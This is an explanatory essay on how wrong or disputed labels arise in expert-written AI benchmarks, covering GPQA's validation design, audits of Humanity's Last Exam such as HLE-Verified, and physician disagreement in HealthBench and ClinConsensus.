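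Carrying the design over to preference data weakens it further, even without shared misconceptions. A comparison usually has two options instead of four, so a validator who is right 70% of the time will match a wrong label 30% of the time. Nine wrong labels in 1,000 would then pass alongside 441 correct ones, which makes the error rate 2% instead of 0.2%. (This assumes that one of the two answers really is better.)

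### Why non-expert failure says little about correctness

When two specialists give the key's answer to a question that three intelligent non-experts with web access get wrong, the specialists probably know something the non-experts don't. The gap between the experts' 65% accuracy and the non-experts' 34% is hard to explain otherwise. But the specialists could share either a fact or a mistaken belief that is common in their field, so the non-experts' failures don't establish that the key is correct.

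Non-experts fail to match a wrong key more often than a correct one. Suppose they choose the true answer 34% of the time and otherwise spread their choices evenly. They then match a correct key 34% of the time and a wrong one 22% of the time. Under Diamond's rule that at most one of three non-experts may match the key, a question with a correct key passes 73% of the time and a question with a wrong key 88% of the time. Applying the rule to the 50% row of the table would raise the share of wrong keys from 5.4% to 6.4%.

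The one exception is when the misconception is common on the web. Non-experts may then find it, choose the writer's wrong answer and get the question removed for being too easy, which would accidentally improve the answer key.

The non-expert test is still worth running for GPQA's original purpose. An oversight experiment needs questions that the supervisor can't simply look up, and the non-experts' 34% accuracy after half an hour of searching is good evidence that GPQA's questions meet that requirement.

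### Model scores and a second group of experts

In 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA, not far above the non-experts. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1 model had reached 77.3% on GPQA Diamond by September 2024. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now ranks GPT-6 Astra first, with 96.3%. Vals AI, whose top score on 1 September 2026 was 95.45%, no longer runs the test on new models because so many do well.

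OpenAI also recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, which makes them a second group of validators. They scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. This is a better human baseline for Diamond than Artificial Analysis's 65%, because that figure comes from the full collection.

The team chose these questions because the original experts had nearly all answered them correctly, and some of those experts were presumably lucky. A new group would probably score lower, which could help explain a score as low as 70%. In the invented example, new validators would agree with the accepted answers 69.9% of the time in the first row of the table and 68.9% in the 50% row. These rates are so close that we can't use OpenAI's result to work out how many of Diamond's answers are wrong either.

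The models' scores are more informative. If a model works out its answers and agrees with the key on 96% of questions, then either at least that share of the key is right or the model makes the same mistakes as the writers. But GPQA has been public since 2023, so models may have seen the answers in training. They may also have learned what kinds of mistakes question writers tend to make. Rein expected this to happen once models scored higher than the share of sound questions. Rein puts that share between 74% and 100% for Diamond and guesses, without a measurement to support it, that it is near the top of that range.

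Chatbots' high scores also make the design harder to reuse. If a laboratory screened chemists with Diamond questions, a typical PhD would score about 70% and someone secretly using a chatbot would score 95%. Non-experts with web access would now need strict supervision too, because chatbots on the web can answer nearly all of the questions.

### An audit using 114 models

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks, including Diamond, without consulting specialists. They collected answers from 114 models and examined how agreement with the key varied with model capability. More capable models agree with the key more often on sound questions, but may agree less often when the key is wrong because they converge on the true answer.

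Item response theory, which comes from the design of exams, turns this idea into a formula:

P(model matches the key) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The floor c allows for guessing, and the ceiling d is the chance that an extremely capable model would match the answer key. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged the question if d = 0 fitted better.

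The method flagged 874 questions across all seven benchmarks. A GPT-5.4 judge read other models' arguments for and against each answer key and classed 81% of the flagged questions as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. The method seems to work well where a model can judge the result.

On Diamond, it flagged six of the 165 questions left after uninformative ones were removed. Land and Bikel count all six as false alarms, but they had decided beforehand to treat every GPQA answer as correct because they thought the questions too hard to judge without specialist knowledge. So the study doesn't establish that the six answers are right. They note that weaker models answered these questions almost at random while stronger ones settled on a plausible wrong option, as GPQA's writers hoped non-experts would, but a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern.

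The six questions differ in how easily an expert could settle them. One asks for the ratio of silicon atoms in the outer layers of two stars. The answer key gives about 12.6, and the models' leading alternative is about 3.9. An astronomer could presumably settle that with a short calculation. Another asks which errors in genomics are the "most common" sources of wrong results that are hard to spot, and two competent geneticists might never agree on the answer.

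If all six answers were wrong, they would make up 3% of Diamond, between the 0.2% and 5% in the invented example. The true share could be lower, since only one of the six was among the method's 200 strongest flags. It could also be higher, because the method can't detect a wrong answer that strong models have memorised or reach on their own. The next step would be to give the disputed questions to new specialists, as others have done for parts of Humanity's Last Exam, a larger benchmark also written by experts.

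## What audits of Humanity's Last Exam found in expert-written answers

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, from category theory to Roman inscriptions. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the questions, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety ran the project and describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Like GPQA's team, they had to accept answers in subjects they couldn't judge, but their review left out GPQA's main safeguard, blind answers from other specialists. Several groups have since audited HLE, and their estimates of the share of doubtful answers range from about 15% to almost 30%.

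### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Each contributor submitted a question, its answer and a detailed rationale. About three-quarters of the questions require a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice with at least five options. Several leading models tried every question before a human reviewer saw it. The organisers rejected questions the models solved, though a multiple-choice question could proceed if the models did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed on about 13,000 questions.

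Reviewers with graduate degrees then chose questions from their own fields, graded them against a rubric and suggested improvements. Each question received one to three reviews in this round, which left about 6,000 candidates. Organisers and trained reviewers approved the final questions, published 2,500 of them and kept others private to detect models that had memorised the public ones.

The instructions told reviewers to look for questions with a single, objectively correct answer, but *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) explains that reviewers did not have to verify the whole rationale if that would take more than five minutes. The limit is understandable, because spending an hour on each of 13,000 submissions would take one person more than six years of full-time work, while five minutes on each would take about 1,100 hours. But questions that several leading models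 get wrong often have long or obscure rationales, so the rule excused reviewers from checking many of the answers that most needed it.

The payments didn't make up for this. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper to anyone with an accepted question. GPQA's writers had earned a bonus when another specialist independently chose their answer, whereas HLE's writers needed the models to fail and the reviewers to like the question. If a writer's answer was wrong, the models were more likely to be marked wrong, and the error didn't hurt the question's chances unless a reviewer noticed it. After the release, the organisers ran a bug bounty for the public to report faulty questions.

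### Why selecting for model failure collects wrong answers

Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, and 5% of the answer keys are wrong. The models solve 80% of the correctly keyed questions. They never match a wrong key, because even a model that finds the true answer gets marked wrong. The organisers keep only the questions that the models fail:

correct keys that survive: 950 × 0.20 = 190

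wrong keys that survive: 50 × 1 = 50

share of wrong keys among survivors: 50 / 240 ≈ 21%

The filter removed only questions with correct answers, and it removed most of them. As a result, about a fifth of the remaining answers are wrong, even though the writers were right 95% of the time.

The better the models are, the larger the share of wrong keys among the questions that remain. If the models solve half of the correctly keyed questions, about 10% of the remaining questions have wrong keys. If they solve 95%, the figure is 51%. When the models solve a share *s* of the correctly keyed questions, the ratio of wrong keys to right ones grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − *s*), which is 5 when *s* is 80%. In that case, reviewers would have to be five times as likely to accept a correctly keyed question as a wrongly keyed one to get back to the original 5%, which is a lot to expect from five minutes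 of reading.

GPQA's test on non-experts had the same bias in a much milder form, since the non-experts solved few of the questions.

HLE's real filter removed about 81% of logged attempts, close to the 76% in this example. But an attempt is not always a new question, because the organisers encouraged writers to modify a question when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Models also sometimes match a wrong key, by guessing or because they have learned the writer's misconception. If they did so 20% of the time, the share of wrong keys in the example would fall from 21% to 17%. The example shows how careful experts could produce a benchmark with many wrong answers, but it isn't an estimate of how many HLE has.

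Laboratories could easily create the same problem in their private data. A laboratory that pays only for questions its model fails, or keeps only the comparisons on which its reward model and the annotator disagree, will collect its experts' mistakes along with the model's. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

### The ampule question

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025. It used human experts and its own tools, and found that 29 ± 3.7% of the answers directly conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence. The Decoder's news report, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, uses the looser phrase "incorrect or misleading", and the difference matters in some cases.

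One question asks how long a pharmacist may wait to use the contents of a single-dose ampule after it is punctured in a sterile environment (its "beyond-use date"). HLE's answer is one hour. In the rationale, the question's writer cites chapter 797 of the *United States Pharmacopeia*, the American standard for preparing sterile medicines. The writer grants that using the ampule immediately is best practice, but says the official limit for a single-dose container is one hour.

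FutureHouse read the same chapter and concluded that the one-hour limit covers single-dose vials but not ampules, which should be used immediately. An independent expert agreed. The distinction makes practical sense because a vial has a rubber stopper, while an ampule is sealed glass that stays open once snapped. The word "puncture" in the question also fits a vial better. The auditors suspected that the mistake came from an easily misread slide in a presentation on a state pharmacy board's website.

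A reviewer with five minutes would have seen a real standard, a precise chapter number and an explanation of why the obvious answer was wrong. To find the mistake, the reviewer had to open the chapter and check which container the limit applied to. A pharmacist who answered the question without seeing the submitted answer would have been more likely to expose the mistake, unless they had learned the rule from the same slide.

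Other cases are less clear. One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the answer given is oganesson. Scientists have made only about five atoms of this element. They predict it would be a solid, some doubt that it is chemically "noble", and published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. But it belongs to the noble-gas column of the periodic table. An auditor could call the answer wrong, or correct for a trick question.

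Another question is about what adult snakeflies eat, and the exam's answer is nectar. The question's writer said that several papers record this, but the auditors couldn't find any, and the studies they did find on related insects suggested a different answer. That is good reason to distrust the exam's answer, but a failed search is weaker evidence than a pharmacy standard that states a different rule.

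Published literature is also an imperfect standard, because HLE accepted questions based on unpublished research. An expert could be right and still contradict every published paper. This is probably rare, and it doesn't seem to explain the ampule or snakefly cases. But a laboratory that hires researchers for their newest knowledge should expect it more often.

### How the rule for counting errors moves the figure

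HLE's organisers ran their own checks and reached lower figures. Phan and colleagues estimate an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% on the public questions. After the criticism, they commissioned another review of a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, and found a rate of about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. They regard such rates as normal for difficult expert material and note that physicians also often disagree about complex cases.

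So the organisers' rate rises by seven points with no change to the questions or the experts. An invented example shows how. Three reviewers check every question, and 15% of the answers are wrong. Each reviewer objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. The reviewers' mistakes are independent.

| Objections needed to flag a question | Questions flagged | Flagged answers that are right | Wrong answers missed |
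|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27% | 45% | 1% |
| Two of three | 14% | 4% | 10% |
| All three | 8% | almost none | 49% |

The true error rate is 15% in every row, but an auditor could report anything from 8% to 27%, depending on the rule. The one-objection rule flags nearly every wrong answer, but almost half of the answers it flags are correct. It suits a first pass if someone rechecks the flagged questions, but it is a poor way to estimate an error rate. Most answers are right, so even a small rate of mistaken objections produces many false flags. The majority rule comes closest to the true rate, but only because the example assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. If all three reviewers had learned the one-hour rule for ampules, no counting rule would flag that question.

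Under the one-dissenter rule, the organisers' figure is 25%, just below the 25.3% to 32.7% range that FutureHouse reported. The two groups looked at somewhat different questions, so the match isn't exact, but most of the difference between the organisers' 18% and FutureHouse's 29% seems to come from how each group counted. The 18% measures how often experts objected and the 29% measures how often auditors found contrary evidence, so neither is the share of answers that are false.

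### HLE-Verified and its repairs

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba then tried to check and repair the whole benchmark in two stages. They split each item into its question, answer and rationale, because a sound question can have a wrong answer, or a right answer with a bad explanation.

In the first stage, outside specialists judged whether each part was valid. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and software compared their answers with the key. Internal experts weighed both kinds of evidence and approved an item only if they had positive reasons to think the question and answer were sound. They verified 668 items without changes.

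In the second stage, two independent teams of specialists proposed repairs to the faulty items, and models generated others. Internal experts then chose or combined the proposals, with instructions to change each item as little as possible and make sure it still tested the same knowledge. This produced 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 stayed "uncertain".

Not all of the 1,143 repaired questions had wrong answers. Some repairs changed only the rationale, which is not scored, and others fixed notation. In computer science, about 95% of the defects in question wording were errors of notation, terminology or format. When the answer itself was defective, it was usually incorrect. This was true of roughly 70% of the answer defects in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine.

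Most models scored between 7 and 10 percentage points higher on the text-only questions after the repairs. GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3%. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, its score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38 points. If all of GPT-5.2's improvement came from the changed questions, they make up roughly 26% of the text-only set (9.95 / 38.04). The results for most of the other models give the same estimate.

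Some of the repairs are easy to confirm. One mathematics question asked for the dimension of a space as a formula in *n*. The experts worked out the dimension for small values of *n*, found that the answer key's formula gave different numbers, and replaced it with *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Anyone with the right training can repeat that check without trusting the writer or the auditor. In a medical question, the writer had traced a complete paralysis of the third cranial nerve to the wrong part of the brainstem. The nerve's control centre is in the midbrain, which a reader can check in any neurology textbook.

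A repair in computer science is harder to accept. The question concerned speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes the next few words (strictly, tokens) and a target model accepts or rejects them. The chance of accepting a given token is:

min(1, target model's probability / draft model's probability)

The question was what acceptance rate to expect in a sanity check that uses the same model in both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so by the formula the rate is exactly 1. The original answer was "less than 1". Its writer explained that graphics chips use different numerical routines for drafting and checking, so the two sets of probabilities differ slightly.

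Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to 1, reasoning that the writer had confused a property of the algorithm with a quirk of the hardware. That is right if the question is about the algorithm, but people run sanity checks on real machines, and an engineer who expects exactly 1 might look for a bug that doesn't exist. The writer may have known something practical that the adjudicators treated as an error. Calling the question ambiguous, or rewording it to specify the algorithm or the hardware, would have been safer.

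### What the uncertain label covers

The auditors classified 28% of HLE's items as uncertain, either because the experts couldn't agree or because settling the item would take unusual assumptions, an authoritative outside reference or knowledge that the auditors lacked. Each uncertain item has a note on the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

The auditors' expertise strongly influenced how they labeled answers. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Among the items that failed the first stage, they marked 37% of the mathematics answers as invalid and left few uncertain. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they left roughly two-thirds to three-quarters uncertain. An item about Biblical Hebrew pronunciation may have a good answer that nobody on the audit was qualified to confirm, so the high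 share of uncertain answers doesn't mean that humanities scholars write worse questions.

A simple tally of right and wrong would have forced the auditors to classify these 689 items as sound or faulty. The share of HLE that needed a change to its questions or answers ranges from about 26%, if all of them are sound, to about 54%, if all are faulty. Both figures are approximate because the 26% comes from the text-only questions. The unresolved items therefore create more doubt about HLE's quality than the choice between the organisers' 18% and their 25%.

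An "uncertain" label would also be useful in preference data. When a researcher can't tell whether an expert or an answer key is right, the laboratory usually keeps the item's existing label or deletes it. If the item were marked uncertain, the laboratory could leave it out of training for now, give it less weight, or send it to the kind of specialist named in the note. The unresolved dispute also wouldn't count against the expert's record.

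### Whether model checks favour the models' answers

Zhai and colleagues knew that relying on models was risky. They treat agreement between models as a diagnostic signal, not as proof that an answer is right, and they say that human experts made the final decisions. But models took part at several points. One of the published prompts tells a model that it is the final adjudicator and asks it to choose one of three candidate repairs or reject them all. The experts may have overruled such choices whenever they were wrong, but a specialist who sees that several models back the same answer is no longer judging it blind.

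The choice of which questions to recheck is also biased. As in the audit of GPQA with 114 models, a wrong answer key goes unsuspected when the models repeat the error. The ampule question shows how this can happen, because AI research tools often find the same misleading slide and give the same wrong answer of one hour.

Higher scores after the repairs don't show whether the repairs were right. Scores would have risen more if the team had replaced every answer key with the models' most common answer. The pattern of scores can also be interpreted in two ways. The seven models with published results scored between 20% and 40% on the original text-only benchmark, and between 43% and 52% on the repaired questions. Grok 4.1, the weakest overall, got 43% of the repaired questions right but only about 24% of the others, by a calculation from the published figures.

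This pattern would appear if the adjudicators had leaned towards answers that models tend to give, but HLE's selection of questions would also have produced it. Sound questions entered HLE only if they were hard for models, but an easy question could enter if its key was wrong, and models would find it easy once the key was corrected. The unrepaired questions also include the uncertain ones, some of which probably have wrong keys that no good model would match. To separate these explanations, specialists could answer a sample of the repaired questions without seeing either key or any model's answer.

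The models' stated confidence is another clue, but a weak one. When the team repaired faulty wording, average confidence on those questions rose by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model. Unusually low confidence may therefore mean that the question is missing a condition, or just that it is hard for the model.

Checking the questions that models get wrong is still an efficient way to find errors in answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, took 73 multiple-choice questions from existing exams and manually reviewed those that at most one model had answered correctly. It confirmed two errors, both in the key to a high-school exam, and corrected them.

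Auditing only the questions a model gets wrong causes problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited physics professors and graduate researchers, mostly at Yale, to audit several benchmarks, and matched each problem to someone from its subfield. To save the experts' time, the audit covered only the HLE physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The set shrank from 202 questions to 116, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

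The model was scored correct on about 96 of 202 questions before the audit (47.3%) and about 91 of 116 after it (78.7%). Its score rose because the audit removed 86 questions. If those questions had defective keys or wording, removing them was right, and most of the model's apparent failures weren't failures in physics. But no expert checked the questions that the model seemed to get right. Any with wrong keys are still in the set and count as successes, so 78.7% may be somewhat too high. Ansari and colleagues note that the scores before and after the audit don't cover the same questions.

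*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) measured what this kind of audit misses, using a task in which a model turns an ordinary question into a database query. Experts checked the reference answers. They saw the question, the structure of the database and the reference query, which they had to run, but they didn't see any model's answer or know why a question was in the sample. The researchers had included 40 questions for which the automatic tests had never rejected a model's answer. Of these, 3 had defective references (7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 20.4%).

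The sample is small, and errors in database queries may be more or less common than errors in physics. But the design would be easy to apply to HLE. An auditor could mix randomly selected questions that models answer "correctly" with the ones models fail, have specialists check them without seeing the models' answers, and compare the error rates in the two groups.

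## Why physicians disagree when grading AI answers in HealthBench

HealthBench is a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. The answers are too open-ended to grade with an answer key like those of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Advice to a worried parent, for example, can be accurate but badly explained, or kind but incomplete. So OpenAI asked physicians to write a rubric for each conversation. Many of them also judged whether AI answers met certain criteria, and they often disagreed. OpenAI published their individual marks, so outsiders can study how much of the disagreement comes from the physicians themselves.

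### From conversation to score

OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries and covered 26 specialties. According to National Law Review, the physicians helped define the criteria, write the rubrics and validate the grading by AI models. HLTH (2025) reports that they were proficient in 49 languages. It also reports that the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, almost ten per conversation. Some conversations were generated by AI, and others came from people trying to get the models to make mistakes.

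According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion has a positive or negative point value, and a grader marks it "met" or "not met". Suppose a rubric gives 7 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about medication, and −5 for suggesting a dose without knowing the patient's weight. An answer that tells the user to call an ambulance but also suggests a dose without knowing the weight earns 2 of the 10 available points, or 20%.

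In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Shah, who works on the medical benchmark MedHELM, called physician-written criteria a very good way to evaluate answers. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark based on medical guidelines, objects that HealthBench doesn't explain why one criterion is worth more than another or link its criteria to medical evidence. This objection is fair for a criterion about drug doses but weaker for one about clear explanations, which guidelines may barely cover.

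Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across many. The published physician marks cover only these 34, which may not be representative of the rest. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, to score the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. On a general criterion requiring no factual errors, 93.4% of summaries passed. But where physicians had named specific false or harmful claims to avoid, 22.2% of summaries made at least one, as did 28% of those that had passed the general criterion. Physicians could therefore agree perfectly on the general criterion and still miss errors they would find with a specific one.

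OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that physicians again wrote a rubric for each case and that scoring now adjusts for answer length.

### Disagreement on 22.5% of cases

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 marks that 186 of the physicians gave on 29,511 cases. A case is one criterion applied to one answer in one conversation. At least two physicians graded each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

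The physicians marked "met" 77% of the time. Two people marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The physicians disagreed about a third less often than that, which is a modest improvement given their medical degrees and written criteria.

Physicians disagreed most often about whether an answer sought enough context (30%) and least often about how it expressed uncertainty (19.2%). Medical specialty made little difference. The rate was 20.8% for family medicine and 25% for ophthalmology, and none of the 300 pairs of specialties differed reliably after correction for the number of comparisons.

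Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which cases would be disputed, which could let a laboratory send only those to extra reviewers. Their model used features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, it ranked the disputed one higher 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second method, which represented the full text as numbers, did no better than guessing.

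### Splitting the variation into parts

HealthBench's creators had suggested many causes of disagreement, including vague criteria, different specialties and different attitudes to risk. Variance decomposition is a way to estimate how much such causes contribute. It starts by writing each "met" as 1 and each "not met" as 0, then treats every mark as a sum:

mark = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

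A physician who marks "met" unusually often has high leniency, and a criterion that most answers satisfy has high easiness. The method estimates how much each term varies. The last column below shows the square root of the variance, which is a typical distance from the average.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total | Typical difference in the rate of "met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% | 7 percentage points |
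| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% | 17 percentage points |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% | |

Differences between physicians account for a small share of the variation in grades, but a typical strict physician would mark "met" about 69% of the time and a typical lenient one about 82%. If a laboratory gave one model's answers to the strict physician and another's to the lenient one, the second model could look 13 points better just because of who graded it.

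Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remainder as noise in the physicians' judgments. Some of it must be noise, but their formula has no term for the quality of the answer. When one answer clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it, the difference between their marks also goes into the remainder, even if every physician agrees about both.

The published figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians grading the same case disagreed 22% of the time. For marks of 0 and 1, the variance among physicians grading the same case is half that rate, 0.11, or about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. The other 39% is variation between cases, and the criterion accounts for at most 15.8 points of it. So at least 23 of the remainder's 81.8 points come from differences between cases, not disagreement. The physicians' leniency then still makes up only about 4% of the disagreement (2.4 / 61).

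Which criterion physicians are grading also explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagree. Few criteria cause much more disagreement than others, although some are much harder to meet.

### Missing information and medical uncertainty

If someone asks whether a child's fever needs a doctor and doesn't mention the child's age, one physician may insist that the answer include a question about age, while another accepts general advice. This is reducible uncertainty, because more information or clearer wording would remove it. Irreducible uncertainty remains even with complete information, for example when the evidence doesn't favour either of two treatments.

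In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of HealthBench's prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across these labels, which covered 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement are the share of disputed cases divided by the share of undisputed ones. They are 0.39 (0.28 / 0.72) with reducible uncertainty, which comes from missing context or ambiguous wording, and 0.15 (0.132 / 0.868) with none. Reducible uncertainty therefore multiplies the odds by 2.55. For irreducible uncertainty, the factor is 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect is possible but a doubling is not.

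The labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas correctly conclude that most of it would remain even with better prompts. But better prompts could help more than that small percentage suggests. If they brought disagreement in the last row down to 13.2%, disagreement across all these cases would fall by almost a third, from 19.2% to 13.3%. This assumes that the missing information causes the disagreement, which the data can't establish.

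Real users will keep leaving out details, so a laboratory can't just remove prompts that lack them. But it could tell its physicians when an answer should ask for more information before giving advice. Coyne distinguishes questions of fact from questions of policy. When to ask is partly a question of policy, and the laboratory is entitled to settle it.

Physicians don't disagree more when medicine itself is uncertain, which seems odd. This may be because they are sometimes grading only whether the answer mentions the uncertainty, and two physicians who would choose different treatments can agree on that.

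*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) asked twenty emergency physicians to judge for themselves how urgently people needed care, on a scale from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Five physicians judged each case independently. Of 667 cases, 217 remained split, and 61 of these came from HealthBench. Linzmayer and colleagues attribute the splits to clinical uncertainty.

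This doesn't contradict the HealthBench result, because choosing a level of care is a different task from checking an answer against a criterion. The attribution is also partly an assumption, since the team used the disagreement itself to identify the 217 cases. Of these, 133 were messages from a Reddit forum, where people probably leave out details that a physician would ask about. Asking for those details may therefore reduce some of the uncertainty.

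Another opinion didn't settle the hardest cases either. An expert who reviewed 20 of them agreed with the panel's middle rating on only six, and with GPT-5.4's choice on ten. A laboratory that asked one more physician to decide these cases would get a label for each, but another physician might well have chosen differently.

### Whether the physician share makes screening pointless

If leniency accounts for 2.4% of the variation, a laboratory might decide that it doesn't matter which physicians it hires. Another of Borgohain and Mariathas's results seems to support this. When they removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns, overall disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

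Leniency measures how often a physician marks "met", not how often the physician is right. A physician who marked "met" at random 77% of the time would have average leniency but be useless as a grader.

The physician share can hide a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose every case has a right answer and physicians make mistakes independently. In one pool, every physician is right 87.5% of the time. In another, half are right 95% of the time and the other half 80%. Physicians in both pools mark "met" 77% of the time on average.

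| Pool | Disagreement | Physician share of variance | Disagreement after keeping the better half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone right 87.5% of the time | 22% | 0% | 22% |
| Half right 95%, half right 80% | 22% | 1.6% | 9.5% |

Both pools disagree about as often as HealthBench's physicians, and both have a physician share below 2.4%. Screening would achieve nothing in the first pool, but in the second it would raise accuracy from 87.5% to 95% and more than halve disagreement. A laboratory therefore can't tell from the physician share which kind of pool it has.

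Removing the seven outliers is also weaker evidence than it looks. In 94.1% of cases there were exactly two graders, so removing one vote leaves nothing to compare the other with.

Individual physicians may also account for more than 2.4% of the variation. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician to read each criterion differently, the criterion's share split in half. That would attribute roughly 8% of the variation to how particular physicians read particular criteria, about three times as much as general leniency. A laboratory could probably reduce these differences by discussing the criteria with its physicians, without dismissing anyone.

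These physicians were all qualified and chosen by OpenAI, and a selected group usually varies less than its applicants did, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a laboratory stopped checking credentials. Physicians also didn't seem to grade differently within their own specialty, but the analysis relied on specialties guessed from the cases they received, and Borgohain and Mariathas say it could easily have missed a real effect.

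Finally, no physician graded the same case twice, so a grade could reflect either a consistent habit, such as always crediting vague advice, or a one-time mistake made when tired. Having physicians regrade some cases would help to distinguish the two.

HealthBench gives a laboratory good reason to doubt that dropping its strictest and most lenient physicians would reduce disagreement much. It doesn't test whether choosing more accurate physicians would help. Private preference data could also show a different pattern, because annotators who only pick the better of two answers have no written criterion to follow and may have more room for personal interpretation.

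### Two groups of physicians in ClinConsensus

In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had two separate groups of physicians grade the same answers. Their benchmark, built at Alibaba, has 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. Both groups graded answers by 11 models to 250 cases, which gives 82,500 matched decisions. The first group had 90 physicians, mostly residents still in training, and the second had 45, all more senior. The senior group was only slightly more lenient, marking 54.3% of criteria "met" compared with 51% for the first group.

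Zheng and colleagues measure agreement with macro-F1, as OpenAI did for HealthBench. It starts with a score for each possible mark:

F1 for "met" = 2 × cases both marked "met" / total number of "met" marks by both

Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "not met". Random marking gives about 0.5 and perfect agreement gives 1. Because the two marks count equally, a grader can't score well by marking nearly everything "met".

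In ClinConsensus, the two groups' macro-F1 ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across the models and averaged 0.772. Macro-F1 is close to plain percentage agreement when about half the marks are "met", as they are in ClinConsensus, so the groups agreed on roughly 77% of decisions. HealthBench's physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases. But chance would produce about 65% agreement in HealthBench and 50% in ClinConsensus, so the Chinese physicians' agreement was further above chance. They may have been helped by having more specific criteria or by all working in one country, but neither study tests this.

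Agreement was lowest on answers by Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to answers that were plausible but left important points implicit. In one case, a patient with diabetes had chest tightness, near-fainting and a blood pressure of 160/98. Claude's answer identified the warning signs, but the criteria also called for explicit steps, such as saying when to seek emergency care and warning the patient not to adjust medication alone. The groups disagreed about whether general advice was enough, and their macro-F1 was 0.253, compared with 0.921 on Grok 4.1 Fast's answer to the same case.

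A score of 0.253 is far below what random marking would produce. It could arise if one grader credited nearly everything the answer implied and the other credited only what it stated explicitly. One instruction about implied advice could then remove much of the disagreement, because the same difference in interpretation would be repeated across many criteria.

Another possible reason for the differences between models is that the same physicians didn't always grade them. In the senior group, more than 20 annotators worked on each of four models, and between 4 and 12 worked on each of the other seven. The four models with more than 20 annotators are also the four with the highest agreement. This may be a coincidence, but the smaller teams may also have had different habits or instructions. If so, the individual graders could matter a good deal, and comparing whole groups wouldn't reveal it.

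ClinConsensus also used its rubrics to grade answers written by physicians. Physicians from leading hospitals answered 285 cases, and other physicians found that these answers met only 34% of the criteria, about 10 out of 30. Perhaps the physicians who wrote them were brief, or left out things that any colleague would assume. In either case, a competent physician might still accept an answer that fails most of a rubric.

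### What an automated grader's agreement proves

Having physicians grade every new model is too expensive, so benchmarks use AI graders and check how well they agree with physicians. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google call this agreement the ultimate validation of an automated medical grader. Their system, RubricsTree, scored 0.787 for agreement with a panel of six experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An earlier method scored 0.431.

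HealthBench's automated grader, GPT-4.1, has a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians, whose agreement with one another ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the conversation's theme. The model's grades therefore match a physician's about as well as another physician's would. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 can serve as a cheap substitute for one more physician, if that is all the laboratory wants.

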